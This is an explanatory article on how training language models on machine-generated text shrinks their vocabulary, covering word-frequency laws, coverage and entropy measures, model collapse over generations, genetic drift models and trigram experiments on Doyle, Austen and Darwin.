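# How machine-generated training text shrinks the vocabulary that language models learn

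## Words, training text and models that learn from other models

A language model is a program that generates text after learning from a corpus, a very large collection of existing writing. People wrote nearly all the text that early models learned from. Corpora now also contain text from other language models, partly because developers generate it for training and partly because they collect much of their material from the web, which includes machine-written pages. Such text often contains fewer different words than human text of the same length, and the missing words are mostly rare ones. A model trained on it therefore has fewer words to learn from than it would have had in human writing, and a model trained on that model's output may have fewer still.

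In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared 8 million words written by people with 8 million generated by language models. The human text contained 122,758 different words and the machine text 46,260. Part of that gap may come from subject matter, because Massaro sampled the human text at random from a public dataset and did not match its topics to those of the machine text.

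A gap remains even when the topics match. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with versions that six models, all from 2023 or earlier, produced from the headline and the first three words. They took samples of 25,000 sentences and counted entries in a grammar's dictionary, which lists different grammatical uses of a word separately. Against any single model, between 5,302 and 6,212 entries occurred only in the journalists' text, and between 2,015 and 2,745 only in the model's. Any two samples of writing will differ in their rare words, which would explain some entries on each side but not why the journalists had two to three times as many. Their text had verbs too unusual for the dictionary, such as "twerk" and "steamroll", and plain idioms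 like "at your own risk". When Zamaraeva and colleagues pooled the six models, the number of entries missing from the machine text fell to 1,721, so the models' omissions overlap only in part.

A single piece of machine writing can still have a varied vocabulary. *SlopBench* (2026) scored individual texts by roughly how far they run before they start repeating their vocabulary, and every model scored higher than the human texts in every domain. Short human messages may explain some of the gap, but the models also scored higher on emails of similar length, with scores from 107.3 to 149.8 against 101.5 for people. This is compatible with a narrower vocabulary across many texts, because a thousand emails can each be varied and still all draw on the same few thousand words.

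### Types, tokens and Zipf's law

Linguists count words as tokens or types. A token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a type is a distinct word. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types. Massaro's two collections had the same number of tokens but very different numbers of types.

Most types are rare. Zipf's law, an old regularity in word counts, puts this as a formula: rank the words of a text from most to least frequent, and the word at rank $r$ occurs about

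$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r}$$

times, where $C$ is the count of the most frequent word. Suppose that word occurs 10,000 times in some book. The second word then occurs 5,000 times, the tenth 1,000 times, the thousandth 10 times and the ten-thousandth once. With fractions rounded down, the book comes to about 94,000 tokens and 10,000 types. Every word from rank 5,001 to rank 10,000 occurs exactly once, which is half the vocabulary, and another 1,667 words occur twice. (Words that occur once in a corpus have a name of their own, *hapax legomena*.) Yet the 5,000 single-occurrence words make up only about 5% of the running text, while the top 1,000 words make up almost 80%.

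Real corpora follow the law only loosely, but they are just as lopsided. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) used a corpus of 9.9 million words, part of it machine-written paraphrase, with about 163,000 types. A tenth of those types, the common ones, covered 85% of the text. The other 147,000 or so types account for about 1.5 million tokens, an average of ten occurrences each, and most will occur well below that average. A corpus can therefore lose a large part of its vocabulary while nearly all of its running text stays the same.

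Machine-written text is lopsided in the same way. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found Zipf's law in the output of an earlier kind of neural network, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites the same regularity in current models, along with a narrower vocabulary. Machine text therefore has the same general distribution, but with a thinner tail of rare words. Massaro plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, where Zipf's law predicts a slope of −1, and fitted slopes of −1.59 for the human collection and −1.97 for the machine one. The steeper slope means that frequency falls faster with rank in the machine text.

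A longer text usually contains more distinct words, so comparisons need samples of equal length. The gap between human and synthetic text also widens with length. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), the vocabulary of human text grew much faster than that of synthetic text as the corpus got longer, whichever model generated the synthetic text.

### How a model learns words and writes them

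During its basic training, a language model is trained to predict the next token. Given "the ship went down in the", it assigns a probability to every token on its list. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. If "storm" follows those words in 40 cases out of 100 and "maelstrom" in one, a well-trained model will give "storm" a probability near 40% and "maelstrom" a probability near 1%. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved more generally that next-token training recovers the corpus's own probabilities if the model is flexible enough to express them, and the nearest approximation if it is not. Training has no standard of good English apart from the corpus, so if "maelstrom" has become scarcer there, the model will give it a lower probability.

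To write, the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. "Maelstrom" should come up about once in a hundred such draws, though a given hundred may well not include it.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

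where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 34 tokens. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text; its perplexity on such text fell from 115 to 34.

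The words a model can write depend on its tokens, which in the simplest models are whole words. A word trigram model, for example, predicts each word mainly from counts of which words followed the previous two in its corpus. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, used such models because a researcher can count exactly what they have learned. A whole-word model can write only the words in its corpus, so once a word drops out of the corpus, the model's own output cannot bring it back.

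Current models work with subword tokens, which are pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make them, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the list reaches a set size. *Augustinian BabyLM* compared lists built from 50,000 to 100,000 merges. Frequent words end up as one unit, while rare words stay in pieces. A model with the units "steam", "roll" and "able" can write "steamrollable" even if its corpus never contained the word. The probability of the word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If "steam" has a probability of 0.001 at some point in a sentence, "roll" 0.3 after it and "able" 0.02 after that, the whole word has a probability of 6 in a million.

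A subword model can therefore still spell a word it has lost, but this is a weak safeguard, because every extra piece is another chance to go wrong. In an extreme case, a small model that Le built to write one character at a time misspelled most rare words in the first generation. Spelling from pieces also makes counts of types harder to interpret. *Open CDLM* (2026) compared about 760,000 words of human web text with about as many from an ordinary language model. The model's text had more types, 49,477 against 44,019, but contained only 54% of the types in the human sample. A second human sample would also have missed many of those types, and the count does not separate coinages and misspellings from real words that the human sample happened to lack.

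### One mixed corpus, replacement and accumulation

The number of words lost depends heavily on how machine-written text enters training. In the simplest case, a developer trains one new model, in a single run, on a corpus in which some fraction of the tokens, the machine-written share, came from another model. If the corpus is fixed at 10 million tokens, a machine-written share of 30% leaves 7 million tokens of human text. Words that would have appeared only in the 3 million human tokens that were replaced are now in the corpus only if the machine-written text happens to include them.

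The other two situations involve a lineage, a series of models that each learn at least partly from their predecessor's output. Generation 0 learns from human text and generates a corpus, generation 1 learns from that corpus and generates another, and so on. Under replacement, each new corpus replaces the last. Le ran whole-word trigram models this way for twelve generations, starting from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Excluding the 1,000 most common words, the final corpus contained 20% as many of the book's words as the first. Developers can soften replacement by adding fresh text, meaning newly supplied human writing, at each generation.

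Under accumulation, each generation's output joins all the earlier text, including the human original. Le's corpus then kept 100% of its rarer words, but this is close to true by definition because the original text is still there, and it describes the corpus, not the model. If every generation adds as much text as the original contained, human writing makes up only a thirteenth of the total by generation 12. In Le's runs on Darwin, perplexity on human text still rose by a factor of 1.3 under accumulation, far less than the factor of 7.7 under replacement.

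Shumailov and colleagues described the general case as a mixture. Each new dataset combines a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest model's output, a fraction $\beta$ of the data behind the previous generation and a fraction $\gamma$ of the original human data, with the three adding up to 1. Their mathematical results assume $\alpha = 1$, meaning that the latest model's output completely replaces the earlier data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that many prominent studies assume replacement, although leading developers don't do this and datasets in practice grow, mixing real and synthetic text. The experiments of Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, likewise assume that data accumulate. This is a good objection to treating replacement results as forecasts, but replacement is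 still useful as a stress test because it speeds up the process enough for researchers to see which words disappear first.

A lineage can also include models from different companies. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines models that learn from one another's text without anyone intending it. For a model trained on text from the open web, the "predecessor" may be any earlier system whose output people posted.

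### Model collapse and the loss of words

Shumailov and colleagues made the worry about lineages widely known. Their 2023 preprint was first titled *Model Dementia*. As they recounted on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected, so they renamed it *The Curse of Recursion*, one of the alternatives they got from Google's chatbot Bard. The version published in *Nature* in July 2024 made "model collapse" the standard term for a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation. In early collapse, the model starts to lose the improbable cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variety.

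Rare words belong to the tails, so vocabulary loss looks like early collapse measured by counting words. The term "collapse" has since taken on other meanings. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict. One is the disappearance of rare data. Others concern rising error on real text, or the appearance of material that no human source would contain. They point out that in an experiment from the 2023 preprint, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which counts as collapse under some of the eight definitions but not others. They think the threat of collapse is overstated in general, but they consider the danger to the tails real.

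Collapsed text can also still contain rare words. In the best-known example, the ninth-generation model in a lineage was asked to continue a passage on church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The list is useless as a continuation, but "jackrabbit" is a rare word.

The opposite case, a model that loses words but still writes well, is harder to notice, partly because its perplexity barely rises. Suppose a model came to rate each of the 5,000 words that occur only once in the 94,000-token book above as ten times less probable, and predicted everything else equally well. Half the vocabulary would be close to vanishing from its output, but its perplexity on the book would rise by only 13%. Readers may not notice the loss either. Riis explains that when the longer sequences behind a distinctive phrase have disappeared from the corpus, a model that counts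 word sequences falls back on shorter ones, so its prose stays fluent but becomes more generic.

Models can use a narrow range of language even without a chain in which each learns from the previous one's output. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared news paragraphs by models from 2023 with paragraphs by newer models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. The newer models' paragraphs were less varied, most clearly in the grammatical classes of words they used, while journalism from the same two periods hardly differed. Some of the difference between the models may come from the prompting, because the older models continued a text and the newer ones worked from a detailed prompt. But if the difference holds for words as well as word classes, a chain that starts with one of the newer models begins with a reduced vocabulary.

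## How vocabulary coverage is measured

To say that words have gone missing, a researcher needs a list of the words that ought to be there. The list usually comes from a human reference text. Vocabulary coverage is the share of its types that also occur in another text:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|V_{\text{ref}} \cap V_{\text{text}}|}{|V_{\text{ref}}|},$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of types in the reference and $V_{\text{text}}$ the set in the text under test. If the reference is "the cat saw the dog" and the text is "the dog chased the ball", they share "the" and "dog", so coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%. "Chased" and "ball" make no difference, because words that the reference lacks don't count.

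A short sample can have low coverage even when it is drawn from the same word frequencies as the original text. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) drew 13,000 words at random according to their frequencies in a text by GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. Such a sample contained only about 31% of the text's types (distinct words), because the text was several times as long. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of both texts, and the fairest comparison is with a second human sample as long as the one being tested.

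Very large corpora have the opposite problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two collections of web text for training models, and found that each contained about 99.9% of the vocabulary of a set of standard tests. Their coverage was almost the same, so any difference had to be in how often each word occurred.

### Rare words and three-word sequences

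Nearly every long text contains the commonest words, so they prop up the coverage figure. Rare-word coverage leaves them out. Le excludes the 1,000 most frequent words of the human source and divides the result by its value at generation 0:

$$R_t = \frac{|V_{\text{rare}} \cap V_t|}{|V_{\text{rare}} \cap V_0|},$$

where $V_t$ is the set of types in the training corpus of generation $t$. Suppose the source has 5,000 types, 4,000 of them outside the top 1,000. The corpus of generation 0 contains 2,000 of these rarer words, and the corpus of generation 12 contains 400 of them plus all the common ones. Plain coverage at generation 12 is then 28%, rare-word coverage is 10%, and rare-word coverage relative to generation 0 is 20%. All three figures describe the same corpus, so a report of "20% coverage" has to say which one it means.

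Riis uses a slightly different measure, vocabulary retention, which is the share of generation 0's types that still occur later. The difference matters once a lineage receives fresh text, because words that generation 0 lacked can then raise Le's figure but not Riis's.

The share of running text made up of surviving words would be a poor measure of vocabulary coverage, because common words dominate the text. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the 2,500 most common words make up about 75% of the text in FineWeb-Edu.

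Phrases have to be measured separately from words, because a text can keep all its words and lose all its word sequences. The three-word sequences in "The cat saw the dog" are "the cat saw", "cat saw the" and "saw the dog". "The dog saw the cat" has the same four types but none of those sequences, so vocabulary retention is 100% and sequence retention is 0%. A sequence survives only if the model reproduces all its words together in the same order. In Riis's experiment on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, twelve generations of full replacement left 47% of the original types but only 21% of the three-word sequences.

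### Ratios and the length of a text

The type-token ratio is the number of types divided by the number of tokens, and it can be calculated without a reference text. "The cat saw the dog" has four types and five tokens, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur while new words become scarcer. Massaro's 8 million human words have a ratio of about 0.015 and the machine-written words about 0.006, but a single page from either collection would have a ratio many times higher.

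Raw counts of types have the opposite bias and favour longer texts. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 machine-written texts with 240 human ones. The machine texts averaged 249 types against 131 for the human texts, but they were also longer, averaging 466 tokens against 273. The moving-average type-token ratio removes this advantage by averaging the ratio over a window of fixed length that slides through the text. The machine texts still scored higher, at 43.0 against 38.5. The human texts also scored more than twice as high for repeating words close together. The models therefore varied their words more within a text, and length explains only part of the gap in types.

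A measure that scores each text separately can miss an almost total loss of variety across texts. *Open CDLM* shows this with 512 passages of web text. Replacing the whole collection with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage removed every word that was not in that passage, yet it raised the average score for word variety within a text from 5.44 to 5.74. It also lowered the collection's perplexity under another model from 15.1 to 6.4, which would normally count as an improvement.

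### Heaps' law

A growth curve shows the effect of length directly. Heaps' law says that a text of $n$ tokens contains about

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

types, where $K$ sets the level of the curve and $\beta$, normally below 1, sets how fast the vocabulary keeps growing. With $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a text of 10,000 tokens has 1,000 types and a text of 40,000 tokens has 2,000, so four times the text brings only twice the vocabulary. The law takes its name from a 1978 work by Heaps, although, as *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* points out, Guiraud had described the pattern in 1954 and Herdan in 1964.

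In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt fitted this curve to answers by people and by twelve models. The human answers came from Dolly-15k, a public dataset of about 15,000 questions and instructions with responses. Three Llama models answered all the prompts in its training portion, and the other nine models each answered a quarter of them. For the human text, $K$ was 12.51 and $\beta$ was 0.618, while for the models $K$ ranged from 16.4 to 28.3 and $\beta$ from 0.531 to 0.576.

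The models' curves therefore tend to start higher and flatten sooner. At 1,000 tokens, the fitted formulas give 893 types for people and 956 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the Llama models. At 500,000 tokens, they give about 41,500 types for people, 29,400 for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 28,800 and 32,100 for the other eleven models. The curves for people and Llama-3.1-8B cross at about 2,800 tokens, so which one appears to have the larger vocabulary depends on the length of the samples compared.

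Matching the samples by token count probably accounts for some of the vocabulary gap at 500,000 tokens. Human responses averaged 78.5 tokens and model responses 243, so the human sample covers about 6,400 prompts and the machine sample only about 2,100. More prompts mean more topics, which bring in more words.

A steep curve does not always indicate a rich vocabulary. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) compared abstracts from the medical database PubMed with imitations by GPT-Neo, an older family of open models. The imitations gained new types faster than the human abstracts, and the smallest models gained them fastest. Since the weakest models are unlikely to have had the richest English, the extra types more plausibly came from invented and misspelled words, because any new string of letters counts as a type under Heaps' law. Vocabulary coverage avoids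 this problem because it counts only words that people used in the reference.

### Measuring a corpus and measuring a model

All of these measures are calculated from a text, which is only indirect evidence about the model that wrote it. A word may be absent because the model gives it almost no probability, or because it is rare and the sample was short. The sampling settings also affect which words appear. *Lost in Sampling* (2026) has a separate measure, the Word Coverage Score, for how many suitable human words those settings rule out. If the text is a training corpus, its coverage shows which words the next model could learn, but that model may learn fewer.

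A more direct test uses human text that the model has never seen. At each place where a rare word occurs, the researcher looks up the probability that the model gave it. Le compares this with the probability from a second lineage that trained only on fresh human text. The average excess loss over the set $R$ of rare-word occurrences is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \ln \frac{p_{\text{fresh}}(w_i)}{p_{\text{lineage}}(w_i)}.$$

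If the fresh-text model gives "maelstrom" a probability of 0.01 at some point in a text and the lineage's model gives it 0.005, the excess loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). This measure detects a word's decline well before the word vanishes from the output.

Le ran this test on the small model OPT-125m, with abstracts of computer science papers that researchers wrote after OPT's original training. Each generation started from the original OPT weights and trained on 30% fresh text and 70% output from its predecessor. In the late generations, the excess loss was 0.48 nats for words outside the top 1,000 and 0.21 for words inside it. The model therefore gave rare words on average about 62% of the probability that the fresh-text model gave them, and frequent words about 81%. Counting the types in the model's corpus could not have shown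 that its predictions had worsened more for rare words than for common ones.

### Rényi entropy

Counting types gives a word that occurs once as much weight as "the". Other measures of variety give common words more weight, and Rényi entropy puts them all on one scale. If $p_i$ is the share of a text's tokens that belong to type $i$, the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

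At order 0, every $p_i^{\alpha}$ equals 1, so the sum is the number of types. Raising the order makes common words count for more. At order 1, taken as a limit, the formula gives Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Order 2 gives collision entropy, which depends on the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. As the order goes to infinity, only the most common word matters, and the result is min-entropy, $-\log_2 \max_i p_i$.

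The orders can give conflicting results for the same change. Suppose a text has four types with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a later text uses only three of them, equally often.

| Order | Name | Four types, uneven | Three types, even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of types (as a logarithm) | 2.00 bits | 1.58 bits | −0.42 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 1.75 bits | 1.58 bits | −0.17 |
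| 2 | Collision entropy | 1.54 bits | 1.58 bits | +0.04 |
| ∞ | Min-entropy | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits | +0.58 |

By the first two measures the later text is less varied, and by the last two it is more varied.

Srivastava found the same kind of split in a real lineage, after fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further) on its own output for nine generations, with short openings from five books as prompts. The main variable was the temperature used to generate the training text. Temperature $T$ raises each of a model's probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to 1. Likely tokens therefore become more probable when $T$ is below 1, unlikely tokens become more probable when it is above 1, and nothing changes at 1. To keep the comparison fair, Srivastava then sampled from every trained model with the same settings.

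At a training temperature of 1, the first 13,000 words from generation 9 had 24% fewer types than the first 13,000 from generation 0. Yet their collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, which means that two randomly drawn words matched only about half as often. Entropy rose because the model used the most common words less often. In the full-length samples, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, and the ten most common words accounted for the whole drop in matches. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words, all four entropies fell.

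At a training temperature of 0.70 all four measures fell over the nine generations, and at 1.25 all four rose. In between, they switched from loss to gain one at a time:

- min-entropy at 0.927
- collision entropy at 0.962
- Shannon entropy at 0.997
- the number of types at 1.035

At temperatures between 0.927 and 1.035, which include the usual setting of 1, the model therefore loses types while its most common word becomes less dominant. These limits are interpolated between the temperatures that Srivastava tested, so the third decimal is not precise, but five new runs at each temperature gave the same order.

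The order holds less reliably elsewhere. It reversed for three-word sequences, where repetitive loops such as "haydn haydn haydn" became more common. The range also depends on the training method. When Srivastava used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, the range ended at 0.96, and at temperature 1 the number of types rose. When the training text came from truncated sampling, which discards the least probable tokens, the number of types fell by 89% and all four entropies also fell, so the split disappeared.

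Even at matched lengths, the length itself can decide the result. In the runs at temperature 1, Srivastava compared generation 9 with generation 0 on samples of several sizes:

| Words in each sample | Change in types by generation 9 |
|---|---|
| 250 | +22% |
| 1,000 | +14% |
| 3,000 | −2% |
| 8,000 | −16% |
| 13,000 | −24% |
| 40,000 | −39% |

A short sample from generation 9 has more types (distinct words) because "the" and "of" take up less of it, leaving room for other words. The smaller vocabulary becomes apparent only in a long sample. The type-token ratio follows the same pattern. Averaged over windows of 100 words, it rose from 0.746 to 0.841, while the number of types in the full-length samples fell by 43%. Cutting "the" from five occurrences to two removes three repeats from a window, but losing a rare word doesn't affect the ratio there, because some other word takes its place.

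Samples of different lengths can also be compared fairly. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they sometimes stop each sample when the species seen so far make up the same estimated share of the population. By that rule, about 15,400 words from generation 9 were equivalent to about 68,800 from generation 0, and the loss of types was 73%.

### What the measures can and cannot show

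The right measure depends on the question. Vocabulary coverage and rare-word coverage show whether words that people use are still in a corpus, and sequence retention shows the same for phrases. The loss on rare words in unseen human text shows whether the model can still predict them. Heaps curves compare how fast two vocabularies grow, but only if someone checks what the new types are. A windowed type-token ratio measures repetition within a passage and reveals almost nothing about the size of the vocabulary. The higher-order entropies mostly track how heavily a text relies on its most common words.

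None of these measures shows by itself that a model has become worse. In three of Srivastava's control runs, GPT-2 trained on human text instead of its own output. It lost about 36% of its types at 13,000 words and its min-entropy rose, as in the self-trained lineage. But its perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which it had not trained on, fell to 60% of the starting value, so by that test the model had improved. More types don't guarantee quality either. Self-training at a temperature of 1.5 increased the number of types by 248% but made perplexity 110 times worse.

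The size of the change in the number of types was more informative than its direction. Srivastava labelled a model as degraded once its perplexity on human text had at least doubled, then tested how well changes in word counts identified the degraded models across 16 experimental settings. The absolute change in the number of types, up or down, scored 0.970 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the generation number alone, without any measurement of the text, already scored 0.908.

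Wide vocabulary coverage in a training corpus does not guarantee a better model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The plain web text had the widest coverage and the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, but it did not produce the best models. However, some vocabulary items that were frequent in the test texts but rare or absent in the training data did raise the models' error.

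## Why random sampling loses rare words first

Even if a language model reproduced human word frequencies perfectly, its output would lack many of the words people use, nearly all of them rare, because a text of limited length is only a sample. If people used "maelstrom" once in every 100,000 words, the model would too, on average, but a given text might not include it. Actual models also tend to use rare words less often than people do, which adds to the loss.

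### The chance of missing a word

Imagine that the model writes by drawing $M$ tokens independently, and that a certain word has probability $p$ at each draw. One draw misses the word with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^M.$$

If a word has probability $p = 1/100{,}000$ and the corpus contains $M = 100{,}000$ words, the word should occur once on average, but the chance that it is absent is $0.99999^{100{,}000}$, or about 37%. This chance is almost the same for any large corpus in which the word's expected count is one, because $(1-1/M)^M$ approaches $1/e$ as $M$ grows. More generally, a word with an expected count of $\lambda$ has a chance of about $e^{-\lambda}$ of being absent. The chance is 14% for an expected count of two, 5% for three, 0.7% for five and less than one in 20,000 for ten.

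Adding up the chances for all the words gives the expected vocabulary coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left[1-(1-p_i)^M\right],$$

where $V$ is the number of types in the human text and $p_i$ the frequency of type $i$. Take the imaginary book that follows Zipf's law, with about 94,000 tokens and 10,000 types. If a perfect model of the book writes a new text of the same length, the expected losses are as follows:

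| Occurrences in the book | Number of words | Expected to be missing from the new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,839 |
| 2 | 1,667 | 226 |
| 3 | 833 | 41 |
| 4 | 500 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 2,000 | 3 |

The new text lacks about 2,120 of the book's distinct words, so its coverage is 79%. Of the missing words, 87% occurred only once in the book. Together, the missing words made up just 2.6% of the book's running text.

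Coverage would rise to 93% if the model wrote twice as much. Starting from a longer book would not help if the new text were only as long as the book. The old words would occur more often in a longer book, but new words would also appear, many of them only once. Under this version of Zipf's law, words that occur once would still make up half the vocabulary.

Words in real prose tend to cluster. A word like "maelstrom" may occur six times in one article and then not at all in the next thousand, so a sample can miss it more easily than the formula for independent draws suggests.

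### Loss over several generations

Now suppose that a second model also learns perfectly, this time from the new text, and writes another text of the same length, then a third model learns from that one, and so on. Words missing from the new text have a frequency of zero there, so the second model cannot write them. More words drop out at each further step.

We can work out how fast words disappear by following a single occurrence of a word. In a large corpus, it leads on average to one occurrence in the next corpus, but the actual number varies, following a Poisson distribution with mean 1. It is zero with probability 37%, one with probability 37%, two with probability 18% and more than two with probability 8%.

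Let $q(t)$ be the chance that the original occurrence has no descendants left after $t$ generations, so that $q(0)=0$. If it has $N$ immediate descendants, all $N$ of their lines must die out within the remaining generations, and the chance of that is $q(t)^N$. Averaging over the possible values of $N$ gives

$$q(t+1)=\sum_{N=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-1}}{N!}\,q(t)^N=e^{\,q(t)-1}.$$

Starting from $q(0) = 0$, the formula gives 0.37, 0.53 and 0.63 for the first three generations and 0.84 for the tenth. A word that starts with $k$ occurrences has $k$ separate lines and vanishes only when all of them have ended, so the probability that it has vanished after $t$ generations is $q(t)^k$.

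| Occurrences at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 | Generations until it is more likely gone than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% | 13 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% | 27 |
| 50 | almost never | almost never | 0.02% | about 142 |

The calculation approximates a word's count as Poisson and treats its lines as independent. With a fixed number of draws, the count is actually binomial, and the lines are slightly dependent because they share a fixed number of places in the corpus. These differences are negligible for a word that makes up a tiny share of a large corpus. The formula would be less accurate for "the", but such a common word is not at risk of being lost.

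In the imaginary book, about 65% of the words would be gone after ten generations. About a third of that loss happens in the first generation, which removes many of the words that occurred only once. The ones that survive occur 1.6 times on average, so they are a little less likely to disappear in the next generation.

### Drift and the Wright–Fisher model

A word with $c$ occurrences among $M$ tokens has probability $c/M$ at each of the next $M$ draws, so its expected count in the next corpus is again $c$, whether the word is rare or common. The actual count typically differs from $c$ by about $\sqrt{c}$, which is a larger fraction of a small count than of a large one. For a word with 10,000 occurrences, the difference is about 100, or 1%, but for a word with one occurrence it is about one, which is enough to bring the count to zero.

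Once a word has no occurrences, it cannot come back. The average count can stay the same only because the surviving words take up the share of the lost ones. Of the 5,000 words that occurred once in the book, about 790 would remain after ten generations. They would average 6.3 occurrences each, so the group would still account for about 5,000 tokens.

Geneticists call this kind of random change drift, and their standard model of it is the Wright–Fisher model. In it, a population has a fixed number of gene copies, and each copy in the next generation duplicates a randomly chosen copy from the current one. No variant has an advantage, but rare variants die out by chance. The process described above is the same, with words in place of gene variants, tokens in place of gene copies and the corpus in place of the population.

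Riis proved that the match is exact if the model ignores context and each generation replaces the entire corpus. A word's count then follows the Wright–Fisher model. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found the same equivalence and compared the loss to the way rare surnames die out in small villages. Before current language models existed, *Structural Drift* (2012) applied the idea to chains of learners that each infer a pattern from the previous learner's output, as in the game of Telephone.

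Given unlimited time, a single word would fill the whole corpus. A word that currently has $k$ of the $M$ tokens has probability $k/M$ of being that word and $1-k/M$ of vanishing.

The genetic model also shows how little some measures of variety register the loss of words. Geneticists often measure diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn gene copies differ, $H = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which depends on the same sum as collision entropy. Under drift its expected value after $t$ generations is

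$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^t.$$

Gilestro checked this formula against simulations, and the two agreed to within 0.5%. For the imaginary book, the formula predicts that $H$ would fall by only about 0.01% in ten generations, even though 65% of the words would disappear.

### Experiments on Doyle, Austen and Darwin

The calculations so far assume each word is drawn independently. Riis tested the loss with word trigram models, in which each word depends on the previous two.

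There were three starting corpora: about 4 million tokens of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction with 55,000 types, 601,000 tokens of Jane Austen with 14,000 types, and 356,000 tokens of Charles Darwin with 15,600 types. In each generation, Riis fitted a model to the current corpus and replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the corpus with the model's output, keeping the total length the same. After twelve generations, these shares of the original types and three-word sequences remained:

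| Corpus | Share replaced each generation | Words remaining | Three-word sequences remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 25% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| Doyle | 50% | 83.6% | 68.3% |
| Doyle | 100% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Austen | 25% | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| Austen | 50% | 81.9% | 62.3% |
| Austen | 100% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Darwin | 25% | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| Darwin | 50% | 80.8% | 62.1% |
| Darwin | 100% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

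Under full replacement, more than half the vocabulary disappeared in all three cases. The size of the corpus made little difference. Doyle's corpus was eleven times as long as Darwin's but kept only a slightly larger share of its vocabulary, as one would expect if longer texts introduce more rare words.

The results for partial replacement are harder to explain. Replacing half the corpus each generation eliminated hardly more words than replacing a quarter, but replacing all of it eliminated about three times as many as replacing half. Riis's own theorem suggests that replacing half should be almost as damaging as replacing all. It assumes that each generation keeps a random selection of the tokens in the current corpus and redraws the rest. If the model redraws a fraction $\alpha$ of the tokens, a word that occurs once has a probability of about $\alpha e^{-\alpha}$ of vanishing in a single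 generation. This probability is 19% when $\alpha$ is 0.25, 30% when it is 0.5 and 37% when it is 1. Over twelve generations, the probabilities rise to 73%, 83% and 86%.

The explanation may lie in which text the experiment kept. Riis writes that each generation keeps a block of the current corpus and adds a newly generated block, but does not specify where the kept block comes from. If it was always the opening of the corpus, for example, part of Doyle's own writing stayed in place for all twelve generations, and none of the words in it could disappear. That would explain the wide gap between partial and full replacement. It would not fully explain why 25% and 50% replacement gave similar results, because three-quarters of Doyle's text should contain noticeably more distinct words than half of it. The partial-replacement figures are therefore weak evidence about the speed of drift. The full-replacement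 figures do not have this problem, because those runs kept no text.

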